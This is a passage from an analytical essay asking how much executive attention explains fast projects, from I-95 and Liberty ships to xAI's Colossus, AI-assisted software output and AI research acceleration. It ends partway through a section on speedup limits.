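The people in charge of rebuilding I-95 gave the job an unusual amount of time. Mike Carroll, Pennsylvania's transport secretary, practically lived in a trailer on the site and made decisions on the spot, and the contractor's owner was there 18 hours a day. Governor Josh Shapiro writes in *Governor Shapiro Highlights Lessons From I-95 Collapse, Vision for Rebuilding America’s Infrastructure* (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, 2023) that "no one had to check with headquarters". Demolition took four days, and the plan for the new road was ready when it ended.

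Extra labour may have saved more time than quick decisions did. More than 200 workers kept the site going day and night in 12-hour shifts. That schedule gave the site 288 working hours in twelve days, which would take about seven weeks at 40 hours a week. If the work needed that many hours, the extra shifts saved more than five weeks. The contractor's engineer said ready-made concrete wall sections saved several more weeks.

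The state also skipped some rules. Shapiro signed a disaster declaration within a day, which let officials hire the contractor without competitive bids (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). He admits that most projects wouldn't qualify for a disaster declaration. The state was also lucky that two suitable contractors were already working nearby and that its engineers knew about the glass from another local project.

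Atlanta rebuilt a burnt-out highway bridge in about six weeks in 2017. Axios' *Atlanta's speedy bridge collapse fix offers roadmap for Philly's I-95* (2023) reports that the contractor used seven crews by day and six by night. It also paid more for concrete that dried faster, so even the hardening time depended partly on the budget.

Shapiro's best evidence for the value of attention comes from permits rather than the bridge. In his first month in office, he ordered his administration to list all 2,400 permits, certificates and licences it issued and set a deadline for each. An initial corporate licence used to take up to eight weeks and now takes two days. He did this without an emergency to justify it, and the change helps every applicant. But a corporate licence is much simpler than a power plant permit, so other waits may not shrink nearly as much.

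### Operation Warp Speed

The US government launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to speed up Covid vaccines. Research had started in January and the first trials in March, so the programme doesn't explain the progress made before then. Regulators authorised two vaccines in December, both developed faster than any previous vaccine.

GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) gives one of the clearest examples of a faster decision. One company said it might normally spend six months reviewing data from mid-stage trials before starting the final ones, and would meet the regulator to discuss its plan. This time it took three weeks. That saved about five months from the kind of gap between trials that averaged 17 months in the Tufts study of drug development. Much of that gap is therefore avoidable. But the company and the regulator were also willing to go ahead on less evidence than usual.

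Companies also saved time by running steps in parallel. Every company that started final-stage trials did so before its first-stage trials had finished, and companies began large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked. Manufacturing early put a lot of money at risk, because the doses would have been thrown away if a vaccine failed. By the end of 2020 the government had committed about $13 billion to vaccine development, manufacturing and distribution. Without that backing, an executive with unlimited time might have had the same idea but been unable to afford it.

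The regulator also accepted less follow-up. It authorised the two vaccines after about two months of follow-up on trial participants, while an application for a full licence typically includes at least six. That saved about four months. It would have been hard to shorten the follow-up much further, since side effects can take about six weeks to appear.

Some of the speed came from work done years earlier. All the companies had experience with the technology behind their vaccines, and one already had more than ten animal safety studies of it. The 11 months from January to December don't include that earlier work.

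Manufacturing was harder to speed up. The goal was 300 million doses, but companies had released only 63.7 million by the end of January 2021. One plant waited four to 12 weeks for supplies that used to arrive within a week. A plant also had trouble hiring the middle and senior managers who answer technical questions about production. This was a shortage of managerial attention inside the factory rather than at the top, and Penrose's theory would predict that money couldn't quickly fix it.

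### Liberty ships

American shipyards built about 2,700 Liberty ships between 1941 and 1945. The first took about eight months from laying the keel to delivery, and by 1944 the average was about six weeks. In November 1942 one yard launched the Robert E. Peary less than five days after laying its keel. That was partly a publicity stunt, and workers had assembled large sections of the ship before the keel was laid.

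The yards also built ordinary ships faster by preparing sections in advance. Workers could weld many sections at the same time, away from the slipway, and cranes then lifted them into place. Leaders made this possible by choosing one simple design and sticking to it, but the yards also needed the cranes, the space and thousands of extra welders.

Economists long treated the Liberty ships as a classic case of learning by doing, in which workers get faster because they have built more ships. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (2001) used National Archives records of the yards' investment and the ships' quality. He found that estimates of learning depend heavily on whether they account for new equipment, and that some of the rise in productivity came from a decline in quality. Many of the welded hulls cracked, and a few ships broke in two.

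Better managers could have spread each lesson to other yards sooner, but they couldn't have supplied it before anyone had built the early ships.

### Colossus

xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* says people told the company that Colossus would take 24 months. It took 122 days, and xAI doubled its size in another 92. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said such projects usually take about four years, according to BigDATAwire (2025). The speedup is therefore six by one estimate and 12 by the other.

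The speedup is smaller when the comparison is with a data centre that was actually built. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the industry, reports that xAI took six months at its second site, Colossus 2, to do work that took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months, which makes xAI 2.5 times as fast. The 19 days that some reports compare with Huang's four years covered only the time from installing the hardware to starting to train AI on it.

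Colossus started quickly partly because xAI used an existing building. It leased an empty Electrolux factory that already had 15 megawatts of power, according to R&D World. Experts thought Colossus's 100,000 chips needed about 155 megawatts, but only eight were available when it opened and 50 after an upgrade that summer, Tom's Hardware reports. The board of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional power supplier, has to approve any load over 100 megawatts, and it approved 150 in November 2024, as CleanTechnica (2024) reported. The site's own substation didn't connect to the grid until May 2025.

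Musk filled the gap with portable generators, which let xAI run Colossus at full size perhaps eight to ten months before the grid could have supplied it. If xAI had waited for the grid, the project would have taken 12 to 14 months instead of four. People had predicted 24 months, so xAI finished six times as fast as expected. By this rough calculation, the generators sped up the project about threefold, and everything else xAI did sped it up about twofold.

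Executive attention produced the idea of using the generators, but xAI also needed a favourable reading of the law to run them. For a time, it had no Clean Air Act permits for dozens of gas turbines in Memphis. According to E&E News' *EPA pokes Musk over using unpermitted turbines for AI*, the company argued that it needed permits only if the turbines stayed for more than a year, and local health officials agreed.

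At Colossus 2, xAI took the same approach further. On Cheeky Pint, Musk said the company ran into permit trouble in Tennessee, so it built its power plant a few miles away in Mississippi and ran high-voltage lines across the state border. By July 2026 the plant had 69 temporary turbines with a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts, according to *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney, 2026).

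The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI over the missing permits. At the end of October a federal judge refused to dismiss the case and ruled that the turbines weren't exempt as "mobile sources", even though they sat on trailers (Stan 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). Mississippi's regulator had told xAI they would be exempt, so the company may have thought it was following the rules. If xAI loses, some of the time it saved will have come from breaking them.

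### How much of the saving was attention

Nobody kept records that would divide up the time precisely. These are rough judgements:

| Project | Faster decisions | Looser rules | Extra money and labour | Parallel work and redesign | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate 95 | Probably weeks | Probably weeks, mostly on contracts | About five weeks, from extra shifts | Probably the most, from filling the gap | Little |
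| Warp Speed | About five months at one company | About four months of follow-up | Paid for the parallel work | Probably the most | Years of work before 2020 |
| Liberty ships | Little, once the design was fixed | Little | A lot | A lot | A lot, but hard to separate from new equipment |
| Colossus | Perhaps months | Needed for the generators | Paid for the chips and generators | Eight to ten months, from temporary power | Little at the first site |

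The columns overlap, so the time savings can't be added up. The generators at Colossus, for instance, needed an idea, a lot of money and permissive officials, and would have saved no time if any of the three had been missing.

Attention seems to have mattered most for redesign, as when somebody thought of filling the gap under the highway. The idea took a few days, and months of extra attention to the original plan might have achieved less. Quick answers to everyday questions helped too, but they can't account for most of the time saved.

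### Delays that survived strong demand

If determined leaders could usually get round physical and regulatory delays, they should have shrunk where companies were most desperate to go faster. AI companies badly want electricity. Gaffney cites an estimate by Cleanview, an energy-data firm, that an AI data centre can earn $10–12 million a year for each megawatt. At that rate, bringing 150 megawatts online a year early would earn a company an extra $1.5–1.8 billion.

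Even so, buyers wait years for large gas turbines. GE Vernova, a leading manufacturer, said in December 2025 that it expected to have orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts by the end of the year. It aimed to be making 20 gigawatts a year by mid-2026. At that rate, the backlog would take about four years to clear. Musk blames the wait on the few companies that cast the turbine blades.

Some of this delay comes from turbine makers' choices rather than physical limits. They expanded during a boom around 2000 and were left with idle factories when orders collapsed, so they have been cautious about expanding again. Even a brilliant manager at a data-centre company can't overrule them, but could offer to pay for a new factory or do without large turbines, as xAI did. A new factory would still take years, and xAI's approach meant using dozens of smaller turbines near people's homes.

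Connecting to the grid is also slow. Musk said a utility takes a year just to study a request for a lot of power. Power plants wait longer. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that US plants completed in 2023 had typically taken about five years from connection request to operation, compared with less than two years for plants completed in 2008. At the end of 2024, projects totaling about 2,300 gigawatts were waiting to connect.

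Most of those projects will never be built. Only 13% of the capacity that developers asked to connect between 2000 and 2019 was operating by the end of 2024. Developers often file several requests to see which is cheapest, so grid operators spend time studying plants that nobody will build. Good management could shorten the queue by weeding out such requests early, but only the grid's managers could do this, and each developer would still have a reason to file several requests.

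Chip factories are a cleaner test, because the same company builds them in different countries. Exyte, an engineering firm that builds chip factories, estimates that building one takes about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States. In January 2025 C.C. Wei, chief executive of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, said that every step in Arizona needed a permit and that the work took at least twice as long as in Taiwan. TSMC had to help write 18,000 rules, at a cost of $35 million, because local officials had none for a factory like this.

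Wei and his senior managers were in charge in both places, so a lack of attention at the top is unlikely to explain why one took twice as long. Workers, suppliers and rules differed, but some of the gap seems to come from inexperience. In January 2026 TSMC said it expected its second Arizona factory to start volume production in the second half of 2027, earlier than it had planned. If later factories keep taking less time to build, the pattern would resemble that of the Liberty ships, whose builders and suppliers had to learn by doing the job.

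Regulation can change faster than factories can. A letter from the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee quotes the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) as saying that it had historically treated even portable turbines as stationary sources, which face stricter rules. In January 2026, the agency created a category for temporary turbines that stay for up to 24 months and exempted some portable ones from the new standards (EPA, 2026). Reilly (2026) reported in *EPA scales back power plant standards amid AI push* that the same rule greatly weakened limits on smog-forming pollution from new gas plants. The government did this to speed up AI, so political pressure can shorten regulatory delays, though this doesn't show that it should, because the limits protected people's lungs.

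### What haste costs

Firms could finish many projects sooner if they were willing to pay more. In 1989 the management scholars Ingemar Dierickx and Karel Cool called the extra cost of doing something quickly "time compression diseconomies". They pointed out that a business student who crams two years of study into one will learn less, even with twice the effort. They argued that, similarly, spending twice as much per year on research for half as long produces less knowledge.

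In work published in 1971, the economist Edwin Mansfield and his colleagues asked companies how much their real innovation projects would have cost on shorter schedules. The estimated costs rose as the schedules shrank, usually more steeply the more a company hurried, because it had to run tasks in parallel before it knew which ones it would need, and add people who got in one another's way.

Economists sometimes describe this with the formula

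C = V × e^(φ/(t/α − 1))

where C is the project's cost, t is how long it takes, V is what it would cost with no hurry at all, and φ is how expensive it is to hurry. The shortest possible time is α, and the cost rises without limit as t approaches it. Suppose V is $100 million and α is six months:

| Time taken | Cost if φ is 0.2 | Cost if φ is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | $107 million | $103 million |
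| 12 months | $122 million | $111 million |
| 9 months | $149 million | $122 million |
| 7.5 months | $223 million | $149 million |
| 6.5 months | $1,102 million | $332 million |

Better management could speed up a project in two ways. If it coordinated hurried work better, φ would fall. A company willing to spend $149 million could then finish in 7.5 months instead of nine, a speedup of 1.2. If management instead redesigned the work and halved α, the company could finish in 4.5 months for the same money, a speedup of two. Redesigning the work saves more time in this example, which fits what happened on Interstate 95.

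The formula also suggests why slow projects don't prove that managers are short of time. A firm that takes 24 months might know how to finish in nine but have decided that finishing early isn't worth $42 million.

Some firms seem to be better at hurrying than others. Hawk, Pacheco-de-Almeida and Yeung studied how long oil and gas companies took to build plants and found that some were consistently faster, after allowing for differences between the plants. In a 2013 paper on the liquefied natural gas industry, they argued that faster companies can wait to see how a new market develops before committing to build, because they can catch up later.

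These differences suggest that physical work doesn't have the same minimum time at every company. But chief executives may not be the cause, since a fast company may have better engineers, closer suppliers or more practice.

When a company hurries, other people often bear some of the harm. The NAACP says the turbines in Mississippi could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and it is seeking penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If a court counted each of the 27 turbines in the original complaint as one violation and imposed the maximum for a whole year, xAI would owe about $1.2 billion. The 495 megawatts those turbines could supply would bring in $5–6 billion over the same year, by Cleanview's estimate. Revenue isn't profit, but a company might reasonably decide that being early was worth the risk of the fine, a decision in which the neighbours had no say.

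### Why famous projects mislead

The critics' objection to founder mode also applies to fast projects. People write about Colossus because it was fast, but they seldom write about projects that finished late even though their leaders pushed just as hard.

Chance alone can produce some very fast projects. Suppose 1,000 similar projects typically take 24 months, and about two thirds of them take between 15 and 40 months, for reasons unrelated to their leaders. The fastest of the 1,000 would typically finish in about five months. Its leader would seem to have made it nearly five times as fast as the typical project, and might believe that too.

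Warp Speed is less affected by this problem because the government chose six vaccines before anyone knew which would work. By the end of January 2021, five had reached final-stage trials but only two had been authorised. A country that had picked one of the six at random would have had a one in three chance of having an authorised vaccine by then. The average for all Liberty ships is also better evidence than the Robert E. Peary, because it includes the ships that went badly.

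xAI also built Colossus 2 quickly, which is some evidence that its speed wasn't just luck. But xAI had the same owner, access to money and willingness to use temporary turbines for both projects, so comparing them doesn't show which of these mattered. It would help to know how quickly xAI built projects that aren't publicly known.

### When one project's gain is another's delay

Fast projects also often take resources from slower ones. The contractor on Interstate 95 moved workers and equipment from three other jobs, and its engineer said the owner "pulled everything we had". Warp Speed put priority ratings on 18 supply contracts, which obliged suppliers to serve vaccine companies first. Some vaccine production used capacity previously used for other products. Fortune (2024) reported that xAI used AI chips from Tesla's supply while Microsoft, Google and Amazon were competing for them.

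Suppose a factory makes ten turbines a month and 100 buyers are each waiting for one. The last buyer has to wait ten months. If that buyer's executive persuades the factory to serve it first, its wait falls by 9.9 months to three days, but the other 99 buyers each wait three days longer, which also adds up to 9.9 months. The average wait stays the same. It would stay the same even if every buyer's executive pushed equally hard, because the factory would still make ten turbines a month.

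Moving one project ahead of others can still benefit society. A vaccine that ends a pandemic a month sooner is worth more than most of the products it delays, and almost everyone in Philadelphia would have chosen the highway over the three other jobs. But a study of the favoured project alone would count the 9.9 months as a gain without subtracting the delays to other projects, and multiplying that gain by 100 would greatly overstate the benefit of prioritising 100 projects.

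Other methods could work for many projects at once. Reviewing one company's trial data in three weeks doesn't slow another company's review, unless both are waiting for the same regulator. Filling a gap with foamed glass works for other collapsed bridges over small roads, as long as suppliers have enough glass. Shapiro's deadlines helped everyone who needed a corporate licence.

Looser rules on gas plants are an intermediate case. They apply to any company, so xAI can benefit without another company losing out. But if more companies can now get permission to burn gas, more will want turbines, and foundries won't cast turbine blades any faster.

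## Where AI has made execution cheap, what became scarce

Software companies don't wait for physical parts such as turbine blades, and they seldom need a permit to release a feature. So if AI writes most of their code, the people who choose what to build and check the results should become the bottleneck sooner than in almost any other industry.

### An order to double output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests they merged each month. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging adds the changes to the company's shared code. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use, so conditions were close to ideal.

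He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, used the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and used colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months as a guide to what would probably have happened anyway. Comparing developers who used AI with those who didn't would have been misleading, because the early adopters were already much more productive before they started using it.

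The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, about twice as many. He and colleagues could attribute only part of this increase to each developer's own use of AI. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using the tools and kept rising with use, reaching about 1.5 times its original level. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 and affected everyone at once. It may have come from better AI models or from something else, so the researchers estimate that AI multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.1 in total.

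Even the lower figure is uncertain. Two stricter methods, which compared adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted, gave gains of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but this may be partly because productive people use AI more.

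The order seems to have had little immediate effect. Output barely changed in June 2025 and took ten months to approach the target, even though the engineers had their boss's backing and an unlimited budget for the tools. This fits the evidence from factory takeovers, where new owners with full authority still took years to change how a plant worked.

### Reviewers fell behind

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests in April 2026 as in early 2025, but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Applying those percentages to the growing total shows where the extra work went:

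| What happened to each pull request | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 390 | 650 |
| A person approved it without comment | 500 | 1,460 |
| Nobody reviewed it | 110 | 990 |
| Total | 1,000 | 3,100 |

*Scaled so that the early 2025 total is 1,000. Approximate.*

The number of pull requests with comments grew about 1.7-fold, slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three a month throughout. Reviewers handled most of their extra load by approving changes without comment, and the number of pull requests that nobody reviewed rose ninefold. It seems unlikely that reviewers read twice as much code just as carefully, though a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it silently.

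After the order, AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. They received slightly more comments but no more rounds of revision, so the delay probably didn't come from developers redoing bad code. From the start of work to merging, they took 22% longer.

The company's output per developer doubled, but each AI-written change moved more slowly, with a speedup of 0.82. A feature could still be ready sooner. If it needs 42 pull requests from one developer, going from 21 a month to 42 cuts the writing from two months to one, which far outweighs an extra day or two of review at the end. But He and colleagues counted pull requests rather than finished features, so nobody knows how much sooner customers got anything.

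### Automating the reviewers

The company responded mainly by having AI do the checking too. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, overtaking human review within months of the order. Late in the period, the company also began letting software approve some changes by itself, which shortened the delay in human review for many of them.

This is the closest the study comes to testing whether attention was the binding constraint. When the company needed less of its reviewers' time, changes went through faster, so reviewers must have been holding some of them up. If every change had still needed as much human attention as before, and reviewers couldn't have worked faster, volume could have grown only 1.5 times. It reached 3.1 times because the company replaced part of that attention.

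The scarce attention here belonged mostly to ordinary engineers rather than executives. Executives mattered because they could change the rules on who had to check what. Changing the rules probably took a few meetings, whereas executives could not realistically have reviewed the extra code themselves.

It's less clear that the automated reviewers did the same job as human ones. Human review catches mistakes, but it also teaches colleagues how the code works, which makes it easier for them to judge the next change. If AI catches the mistakes and nobody learns the code, the company may have postponed the shortage of attention until something breaks and few people know why.

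### What merged code doesn't measure

The researchers found little sign that developers were splitting pull requests in two, as they might if ordered to merge more. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and work on new features grew faster than routine maintenance. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

None of that shows that the added code was worth having. A company can merge twice as many features without selling more software if, for example, customers don't want the extra ones. Bug fixes grew fastest, to 2.6 times their earlier level after allowing for AI use, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

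The available signs of quality held steady. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of their changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these signs cover only a short period and don't show whether code that works today will be hard to modify in three years. They are also weak evidence about rare, expensive failures.

Pull requests also omit the work of deciding what to build. If a team spends a month arguing about a product and then a week writing it, the pull requests cover only the week.

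AI also helped much less with old code. Output rose by 44% in parts of the codebase created since 2022 but by only 12% in older parts, an increase too small to distinguish from zero. The newer code uses more modern technology, which may suit AI better. Another possibility is that people who know why a ten-year-old system works as it does are still scarce.

### What happened to managers

Managers' pull requests rose the most, by about 86%, when they started using AI. They had written little code before, so the increase is from a small base, and the figure comes from only 42 people. He and colleagues think AI let managers return to hands-on work.

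Managers may have written code because AI freed them from meetings and reports, because it made coding quick enough to fit between the same meetings, or because they worked longer. Only the first explanation would mean that managerial attention has become less scarce. In the other two, it's as scarce as before, and managers now spend some of it on programming. The records don't cover meetings, mentoring or design work, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

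Earlier studies don't settle whether AI reduces managers' workload. He et al. cite research that found extra coordination work when developers adopted AI, and other research in which developers shifted their effort towards coding. A fall in managers' workload therefore remains mostly a prediction of theories about spans of control and delegation.

Evidence of gains across whole firms is also thin. In a study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers that He and colleagues cite, people submitted about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most, but they may have had more coding to do in those weeks. Google, which sells AI tools, found in its DORA survey that 90% of developers used AI in 2025, but usage doesn't show whether they finished work sooner.

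The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that, by Google's own figures, AI now generates three quarters of the company's new code, up from a quarter in October 2024, and developers then review it. Google also says that one complex migration, in which engineers move code from one system to another, took a sixth of the time it would have taken a year earlier. Migrations suit AI unusually well because engineers can check that the new version does what the old one did. Google also chose the example, so it is not a reliable guide to how much faster an ordinary project would go.

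### What models can and can't take over

Whether attention stays scarce depends on which parts of it AI can replace. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can do by how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models now succeed half the time on some tasks that would take a person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. That length has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

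The trend is more reliable than the 27-hour figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's method and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions. But a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so the 27-hour figure could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

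A computer can check the answers to those tasks. Models do worse when success is a matter of judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which is harder when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is right.

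This suggests that AI might relieve managers first of checking that a program passes its tests, and only later of deciding whether the program was worth writing, because that may depend on customers who won't see it until next year. In the meantime, easier execution gives people more programs to choose between, so the remaining decisions become more valuable. But Kinniment and colleagues found models improving on tasks that are hard to score, so there is no good reason to assume that AI will remain unable to make these judgements.

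AI can also make each hour of human attention go further without replacing it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people one of two AI models, which Anthropic had released within months of each other, and gave them eight hours of working time to make a program run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older one, Opus 4.6, achieved in eight, so they made 1.8 times as much progress per hour of attention. The study counted only the time people were working, and a project may also have to wait for computers to finish.

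### Did AI speed up Google DeepMind?

AI laboratories should show these effects most clearly, since they have the best models and use them to build the next ones. But Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), reported no significant overall acceleration in AI research and development at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. AI was already writing most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the lab's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate.

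Seven weeks later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict this. He told the Financial Times that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the quality and release speed of recent models, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). AI systems now help researchers design models, tune them, generate training data and find bugs, though he didn't claim that the process runs without people.

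Both accounts can be true. Suppose each new improvement takes twice as much work as it did a year ago, and AI lets the staff do twice as much work. Progress continues at the old rate, so DeepMind sees no acceleration. But progress would have been half as fast without AI, so AI is also a major factor in the gains. The October report compares progress with its past rate, whereas Kavukcuoglu may have meant a comparison with what would have happened without AI.

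They may also have been talking about different things. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November, but a company can release more versions without improving its best one faster. The October report also came out before most of those releases, so the pace could have changed.

Incentives may explain some of the difference. A company has reason to be cautious about claiming acceleration in a safety report, where the claim could lead to stronger precautions, and to claim more after a run of successful launches. The October report gives more detail on how DeepMind reached its conclusion, but it can't rule out an acceleration that had only just begun.

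The 88% figure is less informative about steering than it appears, because the time people spend on each change matters more than whether they touch it. If those changes take people as long as they used to, and people's time is the only limit, then leaving the other 12% to AI lets the same staff handle 1.14 times as many changes. If AI also halves the time people spend on each of the 88%, they can handle 2.3 times as many.

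OpenAI's figures also show partial automation. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the company's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but failed three quarters of the complex tasks that involved writing code to run models. OpenAI still describes people as central to the work.

### Steering or computing power

An AI laboratory can have too few people to decide which experiments to run or too few chips to run them. In a hypothetical project of 20 consecutive experiments, researchers take two days to interpret each result and design the next experiment, which then runs for three days.

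| What changes | Days per experiment | Experiments | Total days | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 20 | 100 | 1 |
| Researchers decide instantly | 3 | 20 | 60 | 1.67 |
| Chips run experiments twice as fast | 3.5 | 20 | 70 | 1.43 |
| Researchers decide instantly and choose experiments twice as well | 3 | 10 | 30 | 3.33 |

Good judgement saves computing power as well as time, because researchers run fewer uninformative experiments. A laboratory that seems short of chips may actually lack people who know which experiments to skip.

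Udinmwen reports that some researchers' coding agents use up to $23,000 of computing a day. At DeepMind, AI agents already control part of the computing power for developing the next Gemini models, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026). Dividing chips between projects is a typical management decision, so a laboratory that leaves some of it to AI is automating a little of its management.

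DeepMind attributed Gemini 4 Argon's better-than-expected score to more computing power and organisational investment, which suggests that chips were an important limit there. Evidence from Anthropic suggests otherwise. After eleven weeks at the company, METR staff concluded that its models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR staff were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this.

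*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a total speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models.

This is better evidence than counts of code because it measures how quickly the final product improves, but it doesn't separate steering from execution. Anthropic's AI writes code, runs experiments and helps choose them, and any of these could cause a doubling. If the main cause was faster execution, human attention can't have been the only important limit, because people were still making the main decisions while progress sped up.

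METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This matters a great deal for whether attention will stay scarce, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The redactions include the analysis of individual bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

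Public evidence is less dramatic. In August, METR (2026) looked at published records of people finding more efficient algorithms and saw no appreciable acceleration, which it called a puzzle given how well AI does on individual problems of this kind. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers "No", based on early results from a new test by Epoch AI. Laboratories keep many of their discoveries secret, so the published record could lag behind actual progress. Or AI may solve each problem faster while people take as long as ever to decide which problems are worth solving.

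## What the evidence implies for estimates of AI speedup

Anyone who forecasts how much AI could speed up the economy has to assume something about management. Davidson and Hadshar's assumption in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) is unusually easy to check. They expect AI to master mental work before physical work, so for a while AI would direct human workers. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI system could watch them, advise them in real time and keep everyone's work on a complicated project consistent. They estimate that this would raise physical output about tenfold, before robots take over and production starts to grow faster and faster.

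| Source of the gain | Increase in physical output |
|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2x |
| Better-run organisations | About 3x |
| More manual workers, as office workers change jobs | About 2x |
| Total | About 10x |

The three factors multiply to 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round down to ten. They call their work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods.

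### Where the threefold gain comes from

The factor of three for better-run organisations comes from comparing top firms with average ones. In a footnote, Davidson and Hadshar cite three studies that suggest a firm two standard deviations above the average in productivity is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm, and they settle on about three.

The productivity gap between top firms and typical ones reflects better machines, more skilled employees and stronger products, as well as better planning and organisation. Davidson and Hadshar allow for this a little. They assume that AI moves firms up by only two standard deviations, rather than the three they used for individual workers, because AI without robots would be slow to improve a firm's equipment. But they still attribute the whole gap between a typical firm and one two standard deviations above it to planning and organisation.

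The productivity gap between manufacturing plants in the same industry depends heavily on how it is measured. In US data for 2021, a plant at the 75th percentile produced about 2.6 times as much per hour of work as one at the 25th (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2024). Measured by total factor productivity, which also counts equipment and materials, the ratio was only 1.7. If the logarithm of productivity follows a bell curve, a plant two standard deviations above the average produces about 4.1 times as much per hour as the average plant, but only 2.2 times as much from the same inputs. Some of that 2.2 reflects prices rather than efficiency, because the Bureau calculates productivity from revenue, so a plant that can charge more than its rivals looks more productive.

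Estimates for Greece and for US manufacturers suggest that management practices explain at most about a third of the gap. Because productivity differences multiply, a third of a threefold gap is the cube root of three, or about 1.44. Replacing the 3 with 1.44 cuts the total from 12 to about six.

| Share of the gap due to management | Gain from better-run organisations | Total with the other two factors |
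|---|---|---|
| All of it | 3.0x | 12x |
| One third | 1.44x | 5.8x |
| One quarter | 1.32x | 5.3x |
| 18% | 1.22x | 4.9x |

The one-quarter row uses Bloom and colleagues' early estimate for gaps within countries, and the last row uses the survey of US factories. The exact share makes little difference once it is a third or less. Starting from a gap of 2.2 instead of 3 would lower the one-third row to about 5.2.

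The other two factors may be too high as well. Top firms are more productive partly because they employ better workers, so multiplying a gain from better workers by a gain from better firms counts some of the improvement twice. Doubling the number of manual workers would double output only if they had twice as many tools and machines.

### What the correction leaves out

The survey behind these shares does not cover strategic decisions. If good strategy accounted for another third of the gap, better-run organisations would contribute a factor of 2.1 and the total would be about eight.

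Economists also estimated the shares for different gaps, between countries or between high- and low-productivity plants, and management might explain more or less of the gap between an average firm and a top one. Good management may also be why some firms have better machines and staff, in which case the estimates understate management's share by counting those separately.

AI managers could also be better than those at any existing firm. But if each standard deviation of improvement in ordinary management practices raises productivity by 10%, tripling productivity through those practices alone would take an improvement of 11.5 standard deviations. The gap between plants at the 10th and 90th percentiles of management is only 2.55 standard deviations. A threefold gain would have to come from something the survey doesn't measure, such as redesigning how the work is done.

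The factor of two for better workers is partly a claim about management too, because the workers would improve by following an AI supervisor's advice. Davidson and Hadshar cite studies suggesting that a worker three standard deviations above average, roughly the best of 740, produces 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average worker. Advice could pass on that worker's methods, but not their strength or years of practice.

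In an economy that is doubling, halving the total output at the start delays every later milestone by one doubling. They expect the number of robots to double in about a year at first, or in a few years according to an appendix. A reader who accepts the rest of their argument should therefore still expect the industrial explosion, but a year or a few years later.

### How much faster unlimited management would make a project

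Davidson and Hadshar's tenfold gain is in output rather than speed. For elapsed time, the speedup formula gives these limits:

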